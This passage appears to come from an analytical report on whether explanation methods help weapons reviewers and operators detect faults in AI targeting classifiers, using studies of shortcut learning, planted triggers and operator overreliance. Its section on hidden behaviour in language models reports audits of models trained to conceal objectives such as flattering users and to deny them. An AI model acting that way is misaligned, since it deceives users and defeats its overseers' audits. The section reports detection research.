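| **Share that are faulty** | **43%** | **11%** | **20%** |

If *p* is the starting probability, the chance of a fault after a flag is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43,

and after a clean result it is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)) = 0.08 / 0.72 ≈ 0.11.

An auditor's flag more than doubles the probability that the classifier is faulty, but the classifier is still more likely to be sound. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is still 1 in 9, far above the 1 in 500 at which the readable classifier in the earlier comparison became the better choice. If auditors flagged 60 percent of sound models as well as 60 percent of faulty ones, the probability would stay at 20 percent whatever they reported.

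Lowering *f*, the share of sound models wrongly flagged, mainly makes a flag more reliable, while raising *d*, the share of faulty models caught, mainly makes a clean result more reliable. If auditors wrongly flagged only 5 percent of sound models, a flagged model would have a 75 percent chance of being faulty, but a model with a clean result would still have a 9.5 percent chance. To reduce that second chance to 1.5 percent, auditors would have to catch 95 percent of faulty models. A clean result from a second method would also reduce it, but by less if both methods tend to miss the same faults.

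### The network that learned the weather

People who warn about hidden faults often tell a story about an army that trained a network to find tanks among trees. The pictures with tanks showed cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest showed sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It did perfectly on photographs held back for testing, which had the same flaw, but failed when the army tried it.

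Nobody has found a record of this project. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions of the story. In some the network learned the time of day, and in one it learned how a laboratory had developed the film. The task is sometimes to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. The essay suggests that the story began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s, and that the researchers had chosen their photographs to avoid the problem. It concludes that the incident probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls the story a legend.

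A reviewer should therefore not cite the story as a precedent, but the problem it describes is real. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test images often contain the same spurious cues as training images, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

### Radar images of military vehicles

The closest documented case involves MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory released it in the late 1990s, and recent networks identify about 99 percent of its test images correctly. The grass around each vehicle also reflects radar, and these echoes, called clutter, differ between vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images.

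*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) split each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, then used Shapley values to divide the score for the correct vehicle among the three. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. Test accuracy, which ranged from 93 to 98 percent, did not reveal this reliance on clutter, and the most accurate network relied on clutter the most.

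Shapley values depend on what replaces the missing regions, which in this case was random noise, so it matters that Li and colleagues also altered the images. They rescaled the brightness of the clutter at random, so that the contrast between vehicle and clutter no longer indicated the type of vehicle. The clutter's share fell, which suggests that brightness had been one of the cues. Networks with many weights still relied on clutter, apparently because they had learned its texture. *IRASNet* (2024) later used SHAP to compare networks designed to work across different backgrounds, and found that two earlier designs still used the clutter.

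*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used a blunter test that needs no explanation method. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128-pixel image, removing the vehicle and leaving a 16-pixel-wide frame of clutter. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified 73.3 percent of the vehicles, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, the figure with the vehicle removed was 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

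Those results show how much information the clutter contains, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it, because Shaya trained separate networks on the frames. The test in new scenes gives better evidence. A network trained on whole ATRNet-STAR images got 96.8 percent right in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 percent in new ones. A network trained on the vehicles alone got 30.8 percent in the new scenes, so the background had probably been misleading the first network. But 30.8 percent is still very poor, so removing the spurious cue did not solve the whole problem.

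These studies are good evidence that the fault in the invented classifier could occur in practice, but weaker evidence that explanations would have revealed it. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods owed their high scores to clutter that the training and test images shared. Researchers had known about the problem for almost two decades when Li and colleagues computed their Shapley values, which added a measure of how far each network relied on the clutter.

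### Planted cues in photographs and X-rays

Only an experiment can show whether explanations reveal a fault to people who don't already know about it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a set of training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97 percent accuracy. Heat maps from all the methods they tried put weight on the background, as faithful maps should.

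Next, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw heat maps and the model's predictions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. With heat maps from plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants firmly rejected another model, trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

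In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later compared cues that people had been warned about with cues they had not been warned about. They added a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They also checked whether each model had learned to rely on the cue. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85 percent of them to the class linked to that cue, and as sound only if the figure was below 10 percent. Similar trials should include this check, because a network trained on biased images may not pick up the bias.

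When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps of the faulty model usually highlighted it, but heat maps of the sound model often did too. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the method, on a scale where 1 means identical. A reviewer who saw a highlighted tag therefore could not safely conclude that the model was using it. If the auditors' images contained no tag, the maps could not highlight one. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

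Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate a dog classifier on the same five-point scale. Half the groups received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
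| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV, the concept test described earlier, rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is a sign of doubt but hardly grounds for rejecting a weapon. Participants who saw the influential training images also gave the sound model a median rating of 3, so the images did not help them tell the two models apart.

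Other results are more encouraging. In a much-repeated example, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that Ribeiro and colleagues planted this fault too when they trained the network. Almost all their participants identified the snow after examining LIME explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown cues after all. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for patterns that recurred across many explanations of a sound classifier. They report that this reliably exposed shortcuts such as using laughter to predict applause.

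Snow and laughter are easy to recognise once an explanation points to them, but a blur is not. Bare ground would probably be somewhere in between. It is easy to see, but it surrounds the vehicle in every image where it matters, so a coarse heat map may not separate the ground from the vehicle.

### Triggers that the auditors have to find

Some faults appear only when an image contains something unusual, such as a symbol that an enemy has trained the model to react to. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, a fork in the picture could make the network label the picture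 a cicada.

The first test applied 16 attribution methods to images that already contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did, even though they had been given the right images, which nobody would have supplied in a real audit.

Feature synthesis, which does not need such images, starts with an artificial picture and changes it repeatedly until the network gives a chosen label with high confidence. People then look for something recognisable in the result. For the vehicle classifier and the label "military vehicle", the result might show brown, rutted earth. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of this general kind, two of them new, on 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. No single method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked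 for the visual styles.

Real audits could be harder or easier than this. They could be harder because auditors aren't given eight options that include the right answer, and because planted triggers tend to have a stronger effect than faults a network picks up by accident. They could be easier because an auditor could test a guess on the network, while the participants only looked at pictures. A later competition suggests that specialists who can test the network may do far better than members of the public who look at its pictures. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entries set a new record, but that helping people to diagnose triggers reliably was still difficult. Yet *TextCAVs* (2024), which describes one of the entries, reports that its method, a relative of TCAV that tests concepts described in words, was used to identify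 all four of the competition's secret triggers.

The US government has run planted-fault tests on a larger scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detection software, and a federal standards institute ran it on secret collections of intact and sabotaged models. Because the collections included intact models, the scores reflected false alarms. The most successful approach overall was trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the fault. But software that did well on one kind of model often failed on another, so good results on models that analyse photographs would be little evidence that the software works on radar models.

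The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses without sabotage, for instance by associating cows with grass, and that some of the same methods can help to find them. This is useful for weapons reviews, where a model may be more likely to have learned to rely on bare ground by accident than to have been sabotaged.

One experiment by Reese and colleagues shows why a trial needs a harmless comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on a sound language model and on one sabotaged to respond to the trigger word "playfully". In several layers, the features active with and without the trigger overlapped less in the sabotaged model than in the sound one. The same thing happened with text that did not contain the trigger, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the fault.

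### Hidden behaviour in language models

Targeting software that includes a language model could have faults of another kind, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the officer suspects. In an audit that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams examined a language model that researchers had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 19 to 99 percent.

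Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which needed no access to the audited model's internal workings and used a second model to write many varied openings for that model to continue.

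Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but on one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16. The autoencoder's features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. With several other tools, the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times on this model. On the models hardest to audit, most tools made the agent slightly worse, partly because irrelevant output distracted it.

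A reviewer cannot use the 58.0 percent success rate unadjusted in the calculation above. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the trial does not show how often the agent would wrongly report a fault in a sound model. The agent could also name ten possible behaviours, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

Success with planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary language models and found its causes by editing the prompts. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three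 tools for reading a model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier planted-fault tests, did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools often revealed the relevant topic but almost never indicated that it caused the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the result of an edit isn't useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and run it.

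### A trial for a targeting model

None of these trials used a targeting model, and their results range from no benefit to finding every fault. A state that wanted to rely on an explanation method would have to run its own trial. For the vehicle classifier, engineers could train 20 versions on images in which military vehicles are mostly on bare ground and 20 on images in which both kinds of vehicle appear on every surface. They would then swap the ground in test images to confirm which versions rely on it. The auditors should not know how many versions are faulty, or that the planted cue is the ground.

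Even 40 models would give only rough estimates of *d* and *f*. If the auditors flagged 12 of the 20 faulty versions and 4 of the 20 sound ones, the 95 percent interval would be about 36 to 81 percent for *d* and 6 to 44 percent for *f*. If the probability of a fault was 20 percent before the audit, the probability after a clean result could be anywhere from about 5 percent, with both rates at the favourable ends of their intervals, to about 22 percent, with both at the unfavourable ends. The organisers should also vary the strength of the fault and plant several kinds of cue, since a method that exposes reliance on the ground may miss reliance on haze.

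### Testing the behaviour directly

The cheaper alternative is to photograph the situation that worries the reviewer and test the classifier on the photographs. In the invented example, testers photograph 600 civilian vehicles on bare ground, and the classifier raises a false alarm for 120 of them, or 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 23 percent. At the 0.2 percent rate recorded in the review file, the testers would have expected one or two false alarms.

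This result gives the reviewer much more information than a flag from an explanation method, which raises the chance of some fault to 43 percent but doesn't indicate its size. The reviewer can use the error rate measured from the photographs to estimate the danger to civilians. The farming district has 10,000 civilian vehicles on bare ground, so the reviewer would expect about 2,000 false alarms from those vehicles, compared with the 40 or so that the review file would have suggested for the whole district. The photographs also help explain why the classifier did so well in the original test. If it misreads 20 percent of civilian vehicles on bare ground, six false alarms among 3,000 images are about what one would expect if only 30 of the vehicles were on bare ground.

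The testers still need a comparison before they conclude that the ground causes the alarms, because vehicles in dirt yards may also be older, dustier or more often farm machinery. If the same 600 vehicles raise only one or two alarms when parked on asphalt in similar light, the ground is almost certainly the cause.

Testers need fewer than 600 photographs to detect a fault this large. If the true rate is 20 percent, the chance that 30 independent photographs produce no false alarm is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. Direct testing therefore detects this fault almost every time, provided that someone thinks to photograph vehicles on bare ground. The auditors who missed the blurred background did not think to test for it, and the agent did not think to ask about AI regulation.

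Explanations can help here even if they are often wrong. Suppose heat maps, feature synthesis and an analysis of internal units together suggest ten possible cues, and only one is real. Testers can check all ten with 300 photographs, 30 for each cue. Methods that are wrong nine times out of ten are far too unreliable to be the basis for accepting a weapon, but they are good for choosing which cues to test. Weaker cues need more photographs. When conditions such as an enemy's camouflage are hard to reproduce, testers may have to edit images instead, which leaves some doubt about whether the classifier is reacting to the cue or to the editing.

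If an explanation conflicts with the results of testing the system on photographs, the reviewer should normally trust the test results. For example, a heat map might highlight the dirt around every vehicle. But if the same vehicles trigger alarms equally often on dirt and on asphalt, the dirt is not causing the alarms under those conditions.

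## Explanations for commanders and operators under time pressure

Unlike a reviewer, an operator usually cannot order more photographs during an attack to check a doubtful explanation. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the largest effort to find out whether explanations help people in that position.

### DARPA's programme

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the program's aim as creating AI systems that users can understand, "appropriately trust" and manage effectively. The intended users were not engineers; the paper's examples include an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator who has to decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

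The programme had three technical areas. In one, eleven teams built explainable models and the screens that present the explanations. In another, a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the third, evaluation. The teams were to compare people who used a system with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and people who used a standard system that could not produce explanations. They measured how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. These results can differ, since a user may like an explanation without making better decisions.

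"DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective" (Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, *Applied AI Letters*, 2021) summarizes the program's results, including user studies with about 12,700 participants, of whom researchers supervised about 1,900. It concludes that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and that it is hard to measure what an explanation does for its user. It also reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make them perform worse. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that operators liked its explanations even if the explanations made them perform worse.

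*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), from a team at Charles River Analytics, reports one of the more encouraging results. People played a small strategy game alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the same helper after it had been explained to them. They could choose when to let the helper take over. Many began with badly wrong ideas about the AI, but after the explanations they were better at telling when it would do well, and used this to improve their results. The explanations came last, though, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

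### Two experiments at Oregon State

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) compared types of explanation. In the study, 124 people without AI training watched an AI agent play a simple game. At each of 14 points, the agent chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw saliency maps. Another saw bars showing how many points the agent expected to gain or lose from each kind of outcome, such as damaging an enemy fort. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each choice before they saw it, and at the end they described how the agent made its decisions.

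People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. But at 3 of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and predicted wrongly, while a participant with none correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. None of the groups seemed to get better at predicting as the session went on. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a later overview by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, concludes that each combination had strengths but none was best overall.

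The agent also had a real flaw. It predicted that it would lose points for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants showed that they had noticed, and all eight had seen the bars. This suggests that the bars helped, but about half of the participants had seen them, so most of them still missed the flaw. Participants had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others, far longer than an operator is likely to have.

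The researchers came to think that people needed both explanations and a method for using them. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. A facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the participants then discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, they draw lessons from all the decisions together.

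*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested this procedure on 65 people who knew strategy games but had no AI training. Everyone saw the same explanations of an agent's planning, but only half used the procedure. The explanations contained ten faults, which the researchers had taken from the agent's mistakes and in some cases exaggerated. In one, the agent predicted that a base's health would rise, which the game's rules made impossible.

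| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The procedure almost tripled the share of faults that people found, but the average person who used it still missed more than three quarters of the faults, and more than four out of five reports were wrong. If ten people used it independently and each had a 23 percent chance of finding a given fault, at least one of them would find it about 93 percent of the time (1 − 0.77¹⁰). The chance would be lower for the hardest faults, and somebody would have to sort through about 130 reports. Participants also spent between 10 and 40 minutes on each of two decisions, after a tutorial of at least half an hour, which is realistic for a training exercise but not for an attack.

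### When explanations increase overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. An operator can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output, so an explanation should ideally help operators avoid both.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 74 studies and found that people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Other meta-analyses that compare AI advice with and without explanations mostly find a small gain or none, and the larger gains tend to come from studies with a higher risk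 of bias.

These averages cover many tasks that have little to do with war. They still cast doubt on the assumption that a human check makes a good classifier safer, because a person who overrules the classifier may be wrong more often than the classifier is. The check is most valuable where the person has an advantage, for instance when the image clearly shows a farm truck but the classifier is responding to the dirt.

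Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Those who saw an explanation of each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone.

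An explanation that leads operators to accept more alarms can improve the results of an experiment and still be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose it raises the share of correct alarms that operators accept from 90 to 95 percent, and the share of false alarms they accept from 50 to 70 percent. In the experiment, where 90 of 100 alarms are correct, operators would make the right decision on an average of 88.5 alarms instead of 86. In the district described earlier, with 20,000 civilian vehicles and 20 military ones, the classifier raises 20 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so operators would on average accept one more correct alarm and eight more false ones.

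| | Right decisions without the explanation | Right decisions with it | Wrong alarms accepted without it | Wrong alarms accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment (90 correct alarms, 10 wrong) | 86% | 88.5% | 5 | 7 |
| District (20 correct alarms, 40 wrong) | 63% | 52% | 20 | 28 |

The operators behave in the same way in both cases. In the experiment, the explanation appears to help because most alarms deserve to be accepted. In the district, it leads operators to accept one more correct alarm and eight more false ones. If *u* is the rise in the acceptance of correct alarms and *w* the rise in the acceptance of wrong ones, the explanation increases the number of right decisions only if the share of alarms that are correct is above

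*w* / (*u* + *w*).

Here that is 20/25, or 80 percent. This figure still treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but accepting a wrong alarm is worse if it means attacking civilians. A manufacturer that reports only operators' overall accuracy with and without explanations leaves out the figures that matter most for distinction.

### The effect of deadlines

Time pressure makes it harder to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. Software recommended a vehicle, and participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject it. With 12 seconds, they noticed fewer of the software's errors. In other experiments, people under time pressure searched less for their own evidence when software offered an answer.

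Explanations can still help an operator in a hurry. In another experiment with simulated vehicles, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) varied how much of the reasoning behind the software's advice people could see, and whether they also saw its level of confidence in each case. People who saw more of the reasoning used the advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster. This seems to hold on average across several similar experiments, although some found no gain in accuracy.

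These are perhaps the best results for explanations under time pressure, but the advice in such experiments is simulated, so the designers know the reasons behind it and can display them correctly. Someone who supervises a neural network may see a heat map that is not faithful to the model, and in that case reading it quickly does not help. The 2025 survey also cites an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations made 100 participants slower and less satisfied.

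Showing people more of the software's reasoning can also lead them to check its advice less. In a related experiment, participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small fee. Those who saw more of the reasoning checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Checking less is sensible if the advice is usually right, but an operator who stops checking will miss the cases where the displayed reasoning is wrong.

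### Military tasks

The clearest evidence of overreliance in a targeting task comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner, 2024). Participants controlling a simulated drone briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them with its mark removed. A robot then gave its own classification, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers in 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in another. Their initial answers were right more often than not, so following the random advice made them less accurate.

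The participants were not soldiers, and they were relying on fading memories of pictures they had seen for less than a second. They could reasonably assume that the robot had better information. But an operator with a blurred image may be in a similar position, and will probably also have been told that the system performed well in tests.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with almost no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to overreliance, and overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introduction to AI may therefore not be enough training for an operator. However, the study compared people who already differed in experience, so it doesn't show what a course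 would do.

A mistake can also change how operators treat the system afterwards. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier doing either a military security task or social media moderation. The classifier made serious or minor errors at different points in a sequence. The study found no simple rule for how the errors affected trust, so a state could not assume, for instance, that operators who see a serious mistake early will be suitably careful from then on.

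None of these military experiments tested whether an explanation helps a trained soldier reject a wrong target. Few published experiments seem to have had soldiers use a real targeting model under a realistic deadline, with and without explanations.

### Wood's case against explanations in combat

Wood reaches a sceptical conclusion differently, by asking who would read the explanation. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody would read it, so explanations have no value during the mission. If someone supervises the weapon, an explanation short enough to read in combat will probably leave out the subtle factors that lead to mistakes. One detailed enough to include them would take too long to read, and might require the operator to be trained as an engineer as well as a soldier.

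Wood also thinks that explanations could give armed forces false confidence. They might assume that someone trained on one explainable system can safely operate another, or that any careful person can supervise a system by reading its explanations, without training with it. They might also treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. An operator who has watched a system perform well may come to see its explanations as justifications, and stop noticing when they are flawed.

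The point about unsupervised weapons is true almost by definition, but it applies only during the mission. Somebody still decides where and when to launch the weapon, and that person can use what engineers have learned about its weaknesses.

The evidence partly supports the claim that explanations are either too thin or too long. At some decisions in the Oregon State experiment, people with both explanations did worse than people with none. But the uncrewed-vehicle experiments suggest that a short account of the software's reasoning can make people faster and more accurate, so the problem seems avoidable. Avoiding it depends largely on whether someone can state the reasons briefly and correctly. This is easy if the software follows rules about things like distance and fuel, and much harder if it is a neural network that combines thousands of internal values.

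In experiments on overreliance, explanations sometimes made people accept wrong advice or check less, which supports part of the worry about false confidence. Another part of the worry is that commanders would assign untrained staff to a system because it came with explanations. This seems plausible, but experiments with individual users cannot test a prediction about how armed forces would behave.

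Wood's main historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an advanced combat system called Aegis. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and failures of communication, and argues that explaining how the system worked would not have prevented it. The case shows that understanding a machine is not enough if the people around it work badly together, but it is not evidence that explanations create false confidence, because the crew had no explanations of the kind Wood discusses.

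### Warnings of unfamiliar input

One reply to Wood is that a useful cue can be much shorter than an explanation. For example, a single coloured symbol could warn that an image is unlike the training data. Software could store the activations of one of the network's last layers for all the training images, then measure how far a new image's activations are from the nearest stored ones. It would display the symbol if the distance is greater than it is for, say, 95 percent of ordinary images.

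The operator doesn't have to interpret the symbol if the force has set a rule in advance, such as never attacking based on a marked alarm without a second source of information. Such a rule would be consistent with the law because, as Wood notes, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and an unfamiliar image is a reason for doubt.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 alarms come from unfamiliar conditions, such as snow or a new camera, and the warning appears for 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Of the 125 warnings, 80 would be justified and 45 would delay attacks unnecessarily. Those delays might well be acceptable, and each warning would take the operator only a second or two. If instead half of all alarms came from unfamiliar conditions, operators would see the warning so often that they might begin to ignore it. The commander should then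 stop using the classifier there.

The warning might not appear if the classifier has the fault discussed above and responds only to the ground. A farm truck in a dirt yard could then produce almost the same activations as the military vehicles in the training images, so the software would not flag it as unfamiliar, and the score would be high. A warning based on the model's internal activity can fail for the same reason the model does, and so can a display of the model's confidence. Such a warning is a sensible precaution against fog and snow, but not against a spurious cue in the training images.

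Once testers have found such a cue, the display could instead remind operators that the classifier is unreliable for vehicles on bare ground, and they could check the picture to see whether this applies. This is perhaps the best use of an explanation in combat. Engineers spend weeks finding the fault, and the operator receives one sentence about it along with the weapon's other instructions.

### What a person can check in 20 seconds

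Reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups, suggest how little time a review can take. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the investigation, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a marked person before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

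The Israeli army denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives. The two accounts conflict on what the officers did, and outsiders cannot settle the matter. The 20-second figure still helps show what a review of that length could achieve.

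Checking a target's sex would catch very few mistakes. Suppose the system marks 100 people and ten of them are not members of an armed group. If eight of those ten are men, the check removes the two women and leaves eight wrong targets among the remaining 98 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 to 8.2 percent.

An officer with 20 seconds to decide could read an explanation but not verify it. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the officer could read 80 words. That might cover five short reasons, such as that the person is in a chat group with a known fighter or often changes phones. The officer could usefully reject a reason that is legally irrelevant on its face, such as "man of fighting age", but could not open the records to find out whether the phone belonged to that person. If each reason took three minutes to check, all five would take 15 minutes, 45 times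 as long as the officer had. The officer also could not test whether the listed reasons produced the score.

The vehicle classifier is a slightly easier case, because the operator can look at the target.

| What the operator sees | What 20 seconds allows | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | Recognising a farm truck, if the image is sharp | Looking for other images of the same vehicle |
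| A warning of unfamiliar input | Following a fixed rule | Working out what is unfamiliar |
| A heat map | Seeing which area is bright | Testing whether the map is faithful |
| The model's written reasons | Rejecting an irrelevant reason | Checking the reasons against other evidence |

Some explanations, such as those from D-RISE, would not be ready in time, and a Grad-CAM map might be too coarse to distinguish a vehicle from the dirt beside it.

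With so little time, the original image is probably the best thing for the operator to look at, ideally before seeing the model's answer. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments is well known to improve results, but that it is much less clear when people benefit from working with an AI's output in front of them. An operator who decides that a vehicle is a farm truck before seeing the model's red box marked "military" brings separate evidence, whereas one who sees the box first may only be looking for reasons to agree. However, participants in the drone experiment decided first and still often gave way.

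The operator may have more than 20 seconds available. One of the officers in the Lavender investigation recalled handling dozens of targets a day. Sixty targets take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each and 10 hours at 10 minutes each, which is a day's work for one or two officers. If that account is accurate, the short reviews resulted from decisions about staff and pace, and more time would have been more useful than any explanation method. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a force that chooses to review quickly will find it hard to argue that a longer check was not feasible. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile is in a different position, because it has to decide before the missile arrives.

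### Training and planning

Commanders and their staff have more time to use explanations before an attack. Staff planning an operation for the next week can read a page on the classifier's weaknesses, compare it with a map of the area and ask an engineer about anything unclear. If they learn that the classifier relies on bare ground, the commander can decide not to use it in the farming district. That decision would prevent more mistakes than asking operators to notice the bare ground in thousands of separate alarms.

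Training lets operators learn when the system was wrong, which they rarely learn in combat. After a strike, an operator may never find out whether the target was military. In an exercise, the instructors know the answer and can give it immediately. They can then use explanations in an after-action review to discuss with trainees why the classifier made each mistake. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that research on people and AI should pay more attention to this sort of learning. Such training also fits Wood's view that operators need long experience with the particular system they will use.

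The classifier makes few mistakes in ordinary use, so the exercises have to contain many more. Instructors could use a set of 100 alarms in which 40 are false, some of them caused by farm trucks on dirt, and give operators the same deadline they would have in an attack. They should repeat the exercise when the manufacturer retrains the model, because operators may have learned to expect mistakes that the new version no longer makes and will not know about its new ones.

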